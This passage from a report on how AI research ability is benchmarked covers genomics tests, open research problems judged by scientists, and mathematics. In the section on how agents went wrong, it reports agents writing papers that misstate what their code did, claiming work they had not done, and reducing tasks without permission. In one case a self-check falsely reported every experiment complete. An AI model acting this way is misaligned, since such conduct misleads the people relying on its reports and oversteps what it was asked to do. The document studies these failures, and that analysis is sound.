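Li and Ho also compared the explanations that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave for their answers in selected runs. They conclude that models often notice a warning sign in the data, treat it as something to clean up, and carry on with an analysis that the sign should have ruled out.

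The main example is a study of how a drug affects the time until patients suffer a medical event, and how this effect depends on their genes. Patients start the drug at different times, some before the study begins, and it takes 90 days to work. Repeated measurements of a biomarker, a substance that tracks the illness, show how each patient is doing.

GPT-5.5 used a Cox model, the usual regression for how quickly events happen. It correctly counted patients as treated only from 90 days after their first dose, and it adjusted for genotype, age, sex and how ill they were at the start. But it left out the later biomarker readings, which affect who gets the drug.

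A small invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that 100 patients have a bad reading and 100 a good one, and that doctors treat 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Without the drug, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would suffer the event, and the drug lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. The event then occurs in 34% of treated patients and 26% of untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps both groups, because most of the treated patients had a bad reading.

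Adding the biomarker to the regression would cause a different error. The drug also changes the biomarker, so holding it constant would leave out the part of the benefit that comes through it. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided both errors with a marginal structural model, which estimates how likely each patient was to start treatment, given the current biomarker, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. In the invented example, a treated patient with a bad reading counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and one with a good reading as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted rates are 25% with the drug and 35% without it, which matches the true difference. GPT-5.6 Sol also excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug. That group would be missing anyone who had the event soon after starting the drug, so including it would make the drug look safer than it was.

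In another problem, an instrument measures the amount of a protein through six of its fragments. Both models threw out four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol saw that two of them responded differently to the gene variant and averaged the other four.

These examples show that the stronger model made better choices, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 had noticed the problem. The excerpts from GPT-5.5 do not mention that the biomarker influenced treatment or that two fragments disagreed with the rest. Li and Ho chose which runs to compare and do not count how often each kind of failure occurred. One of their reviewers, Lex Flagel of the biotechnology company Gencove, had the impression that most agents failed on discrepancies in the data because they were not cautious enough, which sounds more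 like a failure to notice. In some runs the agent plausibly noticed a problem and did not act on it, but showing that this is the main kind of failure would require a count over many runs.

### Judgment about data, with the question given

GeneBench-Pro isolates one part of open-ended research better than FrontierScience does. The agent has to judge which data to trust and which method fits them, and no model grades the result. OpenAI counts seeing which questions the data can support as part of "research taste", but every prompt specifies the question, and the designers have made sure that the files can answer it. In real research, the right conclusion is sometimes that the data cannot answer the question.

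The set-up also leaves out the feedback that Young mentioned. *OmicsBench* (2026) points out that GeneBench-Pro presents the whole objective in a single prompt, so the agent isn't told whether one step was right before it starts the next. Li and Ho concede that their data don't reproduce the gaps in documentation, the scale or the peculiarities of real studies. The data are simulated and only the numbers are graded, although the prompt says that the data come from a real experiment and that the reasoning will be graded.

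To test directly whether openness is the obstacle, researchers could give the same models the same files twice, once with the method left open and once with the steps written out. If the models passed nearly every problem in the second version, choosing the method would clearly be the hard part. Li and Ho report no such comparison, so the score of 28.7% does not separate errors of judgment from errors of execution. Under the all-or-nothing marking, either kind of error fails the whole problem.

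### LifeSciBench and partial credit

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in the same month, June 2026. It has 750 life science tasks with attached files, including interpreting results and writing up evidence. Experts wrote a rubric for each task. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro.

Astra is not necessarily better at the work in LifeSciBench. Suppose an agent gets five of six equally important decisions right. If the sixth makes the final number wrong, the agent scores zero on GeneBench-Pro, but it would score 83% on a rubric with one point for each decision.

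OpenAI used two measures when it announced LifeSciBench: the average share of rubric points, and the share of tasks on which a model earns at least 70% of them. The September table does not specify which measure the 60.3% is. If it is the average, the pass rate could be anywhere from low to fairly high, as with the rubrics in FrontierScience. Even if it is the pass rate, it would not be comparable with one that requires every number to be right, since a model can pass a LifeSciBench task with 70% of the points.

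### Whether OpenAI's test favours OpenAI's models

GPT models take the top places on GeneBench-Pro, for which OpenAI wrote the problems, ran the agents and published the scores. OpenAI says it had instead suspected a bias against its own models, because it used the best of them to find problems that were too easy and make them harder. It also says that rival models at best matched the corresponding GPT model at the time of release.

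The reply has some merit, as it did for FrontierScience, but there is little sign in OpenAI's own figures that this hurt GPT models more than others. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original test. On the harder version, they scored 20.5% and 3.1%, so Gemini lost a much larger share of its passes. This may only be because Gemini is the weaker model and had fewer passes to begin with.

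Developing a test with one family of models can also give that family an advantage. Designers who study how GPT models go wrong will tend to clarify wording that GPT models misread, and may never find out what Claude misreads. Li and Ho state that AI systems helped design and review the problems. If those systems were GPT models, later GPT models might take the intended route more readily. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than the standard GPT-5.5, though their confidence intervals overlap.

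OpenAI gave 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis for an outside check. The scores for these problems in Li and Ho's paper are still OpenAI's own, at 16.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both are well below the scores on the full test, partly because OpenAI gave priority to harder problems. Sol's score is 3.4 times Claude's on this selection, compared with 1.8 times on the full test. Even a fair run by Artificial Analysis would therefore probably show Claude further behind, in relative terms, than a run on all 129 problems. An independent run can reveal an unfair harness or a reporting error, but it cannot correct for the choice of problems.

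There are also few recent scores from competitors to compare with. OpenAI's September table has no GeneBench-Pro scores for other companies' models. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions in GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench and MedChemBench (an internal OpenAI test). It does not explain why scores for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are missing.

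### The forecast of saturation by the end of 2026

In June, OpenAI wrote that GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of the year if progress continued at the same pace. The forecast had some basis at the time, since the pass rate had more than doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 37.1% in September was a like-for-like gain of 4.8 points over Sol in about two months. OpenAI's September table gives Sol 32.3%, on what its notes call version 13 of the test. Comparing Astra with the 28.7% that Sol scored in June would overstate the gain, at 8.4 points. If the score kept rising at the like-for-like rate, it would reach about 47% by the end of December. The odds of success tripled between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and rose by about a quarter between Sol and Astra.

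OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and supported its claims about the model's scientific ability with other tests. The forecast will turn out to be wrong unless the new model's GeneBench-Pro score rose far more than its predecessor's did.

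## Open research questions judged by the scientists who set them

Real open questions, unlike the problems in GeneBench-Pro, have no known answers, so two groups relied on the judgment of the scientists who posed them. One group asked the scientists in advance what a successful paper would have to contain, and the other asked them to review the finished papers as they would for a conference.

### Fifteen open problems from national laboratories

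Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Into the Unknown*, collecting 15 problems from ten scientists, most of whom work or used to work at US Department of Energy laboratories. For each problem, a scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers. As far as the scientist knew, the follow-up was unpublished and would deserve publication if done well. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent can do all the experiments on a computer.

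The scientists also set the conditions for success. One problem is to find a better rule for choosing where an automatic instrument should measure next. For the strongest result, the new rule must match the best accuracy of two older rules on at least four of five test functions, using at most half as many measurements. About half of the problems have no such numerical target. In one of these, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and it must first decide which experiment would show this.

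Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task description that listed every condition in the rubrics. It had to submit a new paper, its code and logs. The agents had internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the testers restarted it and had it check its own work, for up to five rounds.

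A paper had to clear three gates:

- *Integrity.* The paper describes the work honestly. For example, every number matches an entry in the logs.
- *Completeness.* The agent has handed in everything that the task description requires.
- *The scientist's bar.* The work meets the conditions for success.

Lee and colleagues scored each gate separately, and a paper was valid only if it passed all three. To pass a gate, it needed the top rating on every criterion. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a criterion if it did so in at least three of the four gradings.

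### 135 papers and no success

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. None of their 135 papers met the scientist's standard, so none was valid. Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate, all from three agents.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity gate, out of 15 | Share of completeness and scientist's criteria met | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's criteria, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
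| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 83.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 74.9% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80.0% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44.3% | 0 |

Only one paper was complete. Astra wrote it, and it also passed the integrity gate.

Meeting every criterion is very demanding. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the grading in *Beyond fabrication*, and their totals average about 18 integrity criteria and 61 others per paper. If Astra met each of those 61 independently with a probability of 83.6%, it would meet all of them about once in 55,000 papers. An agent would need a rate of 98.9% to meet them all half the time. The criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows why a score of zero reveals little about how good the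 best papers were. Twelve papers met at least 90% of the scientist's criteria.

The judge also faulted more papers for inadequate files or records (128), such as a dated plan from before the experiments or a log for every training run, than for failing to meet the scientific targets (83). Lee and colleagues did not have scientists write follow-ups under the same rules, so nobody knows how many good human papers would pass. Nobody has published an attempt at these problems either, so some targets may be impossible for anyone to meet.

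Lee and colleagues say the existing test closest to theirs is Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, which has 70 tasks from researchers' own workflows. The researchers have already run these workflows, so each task comes with a reference solution and automatic tests. Astra solved 68.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 63.3%. The contrast with zero on Lee and colleagues' test fits the claim that models struggle when tasks are open. But meeting some 80 criteria for a whole paper is probably also harder than passing the automatic tests for one workflow.

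### How the agents went wrong

The integrity results are harder to attribute to strict marking, because the agents knew the rules in advance and Astra's 11 passes show that an agent can follow them. Of the 114 papers that failed this gate, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not. Many papers had several of these faults. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if a program had computed them.

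Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs to see how such papers came about. In 58, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script covered only one of those settings. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. That program took its list of experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

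In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on, much like the agents that noticed a fault in GeneBench-Pro's data and didn't act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to improve a method for calculating the energies and forces of atoms in metals. After many attempts, it acknowledged that its method missed the target for learning from less data and did worse than the old method on all three additional metals. It then wrote the paper around these results. An honest negative result is useful, and a researcher who had run out of ideas might reasonably do the same, but Sol had no deadline and its median run lasted only 2.9 hours.

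In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The faults counted as "integrity failures" are often milder than the fraud the term suggests. In their reanalysis, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine. The judge failed papers on 52% of the criteria that compare the paper with the code, but on only 1% of those that check for typed-in results.

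The researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where wrong numbers come from. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211. The agent's files supported 158 of these. Another 47 were in the files but stood for something other than what the agent reported, and six did not appear there as results. In one paper, the agent gave its new method a fidelity of 0.9992, a figure that belonged to the baseline. In others, it reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three.

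After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the wrong-source group. They conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment and seldom report numbers that have no source. Their control test weakens this conclusion. They altered the last digits of reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and searched the files for the altered versions. Nearly nine in ten turned up somewhere, and 72% still did when the search excluded bulk data. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something by coincidence.

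One of their examples may be such a coincidence. The agent reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many quantum operations, and the only match in its files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Other cases look like real mix-ups, so misattribution is clearly common, but the 81% doesn't show that agents rarely invent numbers. The control test shows that just searching an agent's files for a number is a very poor way to verify it.

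Longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the association disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for differences between agents and between problems. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity gate and 9.2 hours for those that failed. The slow agents were mostly the weak ones, with a median of 1.3 hours for Astra and 19.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. There is therefore no evidence that stopping an agent earlier would make its papers more honest.

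### A contestant as the judge

Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came first. To see whether the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12, while Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by open-weight models (models that anyone can download), so favouritism by Astra cannot be the only reason for OpenAI's lead. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, although this could be due to chance.

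For a second check that didn't use a language model as judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in a paper with the labels in the agent's result files. It confirmed 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. This supports the ranking but probably exaggerates the gap. Among numbers the researchers had checked by hand, the program confirmed only about half of those with a correct source. At that rate it could confirm little more than half of any agent's numbers. Astra and Sol exceeded that, so OpenAI's models probably also label their files in a way that makes matches easier for the program to find. The figure for Astra comes from only four papers.

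To check the verdicts on scientific quality, which neither of these checks covers, Lee and colleagues asked each scientist to read three anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They split the replies into separate criticisms and looked for each one in Astra's grading. Astra agreed with all 41 judgments on whether a paper achieved the goal of the follow-up. It reached the same verdict on 104 of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists named as reviewers (78%), but on only 35 of their 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact (48%), partly because the rubrics did not cover the rest.

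Because this comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, it can reveal faults that Astra missed but not whether Astra reported faults that weren't there. A judge that failed every paper on everything would agree with every criticism. Whether Astra was too harsh matters more than whether it missed faults, because the main finding is that all 135 papers failed. The scientists did not read any of Astra's own papers, which came closest to passing.

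One result suggests that another judge might have passed a paper. In a consistency test, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 52 papers four times each. Its gradings disagreed about whether one paper had cleared all three gates, so at least one of the four must have passed it.

### One agent's six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test without a rubric of this kind. In this test, called a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The first two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

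The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. For each question, it had $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for renting graphics processors, and five days, which the testers later extended to six.

One question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. It reads labelled examples together with the new cases and needs no retraining. If the new cases differ from the examples, its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this drop before anyone knows the right answers for the new cases. The alarm should stay silent if the data have changed but the predictions are still good. It should also rely on something specific to this type of model, so that it would work less well on older models.

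The agent started well. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, found the agent's first ideas similar to those his own team had started with. The agent considered six approaches, beginning with the most ambitious, and tested them on data it had artificially shifted. It had rejected all six within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left.

At this point the agent changed its goal and set out to show that a TabPFN model's internal workings offer no advantage for such an alarm, a plan it never revised. A researcher might instead have looked for a seventh approach or a better test of the first.

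It handled the practical work well. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. When an experiment on a second model seemed to overturn its negative finding, it rechecked the statistics and found an error.

The agent then sent its draft to AI reviewers and revised it over ten rounds, and they gave it a "weak reject" each time. It narrowed its claims and added caveats, but its last self-review still contained the central objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that none would work. The agent declared the project finished with 3.5 hours left. The testers gave it another day, and it submitted its final version with 59% of its model budget unspent.

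Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. He called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. He also recognised the alarm that the agent recommended in place of the six as an existing method, or part of one. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Still, Nguyen confirmed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and he praised its candour about limitations.

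The test's design may be partly to blame. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have encouraged it to write a paper with a negative result.

### A second rejection

The other question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers control by changing the model's internal weights. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and the run used just over a third of its model budget. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the original paper, gave the result 2 out of 6. He objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits. He also suspected that its main measure was circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

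Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. In five cases, a helper agent reported something false, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity gate. However, a careless mismatch between paper and code is enough to fail an integrity criterion, whereas Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception. The instruction to double-check may also explain some of the difference.

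Before the experiments, 12 of the coauthors predicted the outcome. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine wrongly expected the agent to get stuck in engineering errors it could not resolve.

### Whether the harness is to blame

OpenClaw may have caused some of these failures. The harness has to condense older material during a run of several days, and instructions can get lost. Both agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time at the start but later ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. A bug also crashed the session repeatedly. The testers' fix restarted the agent with a short summary, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because the two papers were equally poor. But two runs are weak evidence for that,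 and the run with more restarts got the lower score.

Two of the project's leaders summarised the work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A reader commented that budgeting time, keeping track of a long-term goal and deciding when work is good enough seem to depend on the whole system, not the model alone. Of the 12 coauthors asked beforehand whether a better harness could prevent a failure, three had said yes and eight had said maybe. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from one harness to another shows that the harness can have a very large effect.

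Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, although it did find a real dataset with a natural shift. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. How an agent manages its budget thus seems to depend on the model or the harness, but both set-ups produced weak experiments. This verdict is less certain than the first two because Kirgis and colleagues do not report that the original authors reviewed Sol's paper.

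*Into the Unknown* tested nine agents, eight of them in harnesses built for their models. Those eight showed the same habits, including easily satisfied checks and a reluctance to go back and try something else, so OpenClaw is unlikely to have been the main cause. All current harnesses might still share a weakness that a better design would fix. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 try to improve their own harness after the pilot runs, with limited success. A proper test would run one model in several harnesses and send all the papers to the same reviewers.

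### Two papers and reviewers who knew

The small sample is a more serious limitation. Two questions, both in machine learning, are too few to estimate a success rate, and agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity. There was also no comparison with human researchers working under the same six-day limit, as the original authors had months and far more computing time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models, and in *Into the Unknown* newer models did much better than Opus 4.8, though still not well enough.

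The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa noted privately that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a comment he said he would leave out of a review. An outsider might not have held that against it. But blind review can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents' own AI reviewers, which saw only the finished document, never recommended acceptance either, though one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

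Kirgis and colleagues also disclose their possible biases. Some of the project's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and a finding that agents cannot do open-ended AI research fits that view. The reviewers are coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team also worked on the original TabPFN paper. To limit the effect of these biases, the team recruited coauthors with other views and published the reviews and most other records.

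The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see poor reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. Both runs began with good ideas, which is some evidence against a simple lack of creativity. The agents ran short of ideas only after their first experiments had failed, when they were already defending a conclusion.

### What the scientists noticed

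The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the same faults as the human ones, but Nguyen and Africa knew which faults were fatal. The AI reviews listed those among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An agent that fixes nine minor faults and leaves the fatal one will improve its score on most rubrics, but its paper will still deserve rejection.

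Similarly, in *Into the Unknown*, the scientist who had set the problem about atoms in metals complained that a paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. Astra had given the paper top marks on this point because it included comparisons with earlier methods. Another scientist wrote that the papers "do not tell a story".

Experts can also give credit for results that nobody planned for. Africa singled out one such result in the paper he rejected. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained models only on the style of such answers, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Africa knew of no published paper with this finding.

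## Mathematics, where open problems have checkable answers

In *Into the Unknown*, the agents worked on problems that were both unsolved and hard to judge, and either property might explain why every paper failed. Mathematics separates the two, because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line even if the problem has been open for decades. Models should do badly on open mathematics too if they fail because a problem has no known answer, but much better if they fail because success is hard to check.

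### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems whose authors know the answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to the technology site QbitAI. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the scores in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41 problems, so Astra probably solved 40.

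The last score comes from a corrected set. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after errors turned up in 42% of its problems. If Tier 4 had the same error rate, a perfect solver could still have scored about 58% on the old version, so faulty problems can't explain scores of 5% or 13%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions. That could have helped its models, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected set, so most of the rise must have another cause.

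### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models under fixed conditions on 68 conjectures that mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved as of August 2026. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 from 652 open questions for their interest and difficulty. He required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

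The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

The oldest problem in the set shows why a proof checker is useful. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Anyone can confirm this by adding up the 16 selections from each set. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set can settle the conjecture, because it covers every n. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems can't be settled by a single example either, so a test that accepts only checkable objects, such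 as graphs or polynomials, has to leave out most of mathematics.

Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof doesn't establish how large n has to be. The disproof cost $405, over the limit, so it doesn't count towards Astra's score. Within the limit, Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

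Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. When Epoch AI repeated those two problems, Astra solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, so the successes were not lucky guesses. With larger budgets it also solved three others, including the 1931 conjecture. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

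### Unsolved or hard to check

A program can check the answers on both tests, but Astra scores 97.6% on one and 3% on the other, so having answers that a program can check is evidently not enough for success.

However, the fall can't be attributed solely to the problems being unsolved. Open problems have survived people's attempts to solve them, and Bloom looked for the hardest ones. Having to write proofs in Lean makes the task harder still. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős question, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, its proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. Some of Astra's failed attempts may have contained a correct idea that it could not formalise within the budget.

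A project called First Proof tests the opposite combination, problems that have solutions but no cheap check. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. The answers are proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the first round, notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the second round, thirty referees judged the work of four AI systems. Together with the tests already described, this gives all four combinations:

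| | Someone already had the answer | Nobody had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the result | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Erdős: 3% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Referees or a rubric decide | First Proof, second round: 7 of 10 problems received at least one passing grade | *Into the Unknown*: none of 135 papers |

In both rows, the success rate falls nearly to zero when nobody knows the answer. It falls much less when the answer is known but harder to check. This is some evidence that models fail on open problems mainly because the problems are difficult, and less because success is hard to verify. The evidence is weak because the four tests differ in subject, length and pass mark, and because one passing grade for any of four systems is a lenient standard.

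### The October manuscripts

The 3% was also soon out of date as a guide to what AI could do. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI.

OpenAI had already reported progress on prime numbers when it launched Astra. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps, which had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI published both proofs with verification materials. Its statement that Astra "helped" with the 186 result leaves it unclear how much people contributed.

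The October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The verification is incomplete. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14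 more to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The release also does not give a success rate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000 gives 9%, but a group of results is not equivalent to a problem, and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Even so, hundreds of new results, many with machine-checked proofs, would be very hard to explain if models could only reproduce known answers.

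### What a proof checker leaves to people

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

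The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is about what has to be proved. OpenAI claimed in October that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with a favourable assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the official description of the prize excludes this weak kind of existence unless other properties come with it. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection does not depend on an error in the proof, and the prize question would still be open even if Lean accepted every line.

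A checker also doesn't test whether a proof is original or readable, and both are part of what makes a good paper. OpenAI announced ten results in August, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI slop", Infobae reports, while another mathematician thought the papers he had looked at cited others better.

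### Solving problems again

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested seven agents on 40 problems that had been open until 2026, to measure discovery separately from search. Each agent had three hours and one attempt per problem, and had to produce a Lean proof.

Without access to literature, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 problems. With the live web they solved up to 27, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts the agent had fetched a source containing the solution. On one Erdős problem, all 28 attempts without the live web failed, while 11 of the 14 attempts with it succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or forum thread, which links to a proof. Access to only the literature that predated the solutions gave no consistent benefit.

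People have mistaken this kind of search for discovery before. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

The low closed-book scores seem to conflict with OpenAI's October release, especially since AI systems had supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, but several differences could explain this. Yao and colleagues did not test Astra or the unreleased model. They measured success on problems chosen in advance, whereas OpenAI published a selection of its successes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models also typically stopped within about four minutes when allowed to choose when to stop. When Yao and colleagues made them continue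 until time ran out, Claude's score rose from 0 to 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 2 to 7.

Most of the successes were also on easy problems. Across all runs without the live web, three problems with short solutions account for 44 of the 53 successes. Three of GPT-6.1 Sol's seven successes were on problems that an OpenAI model had already solved, or whose solutions might have been in its training data. OpenFrontiers is good evidence against assuming that a typical agent can match the best announced results, but it does not establish a limit on what larger systems can do.

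### Rewards that a program can compute

The usual explanation for models' strength in mathematics is a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely in future. The reward is "verifiable" when a program can work it out. With a proof checker, one common version goes like this:

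1. The developer gives the model a theorem stated in Lean, and the model writes eight proofs.
2. The checker accepts two proofs, which get a reward of 1, and rejects six, which get 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.25. The accepted proofs now have a value of +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25.
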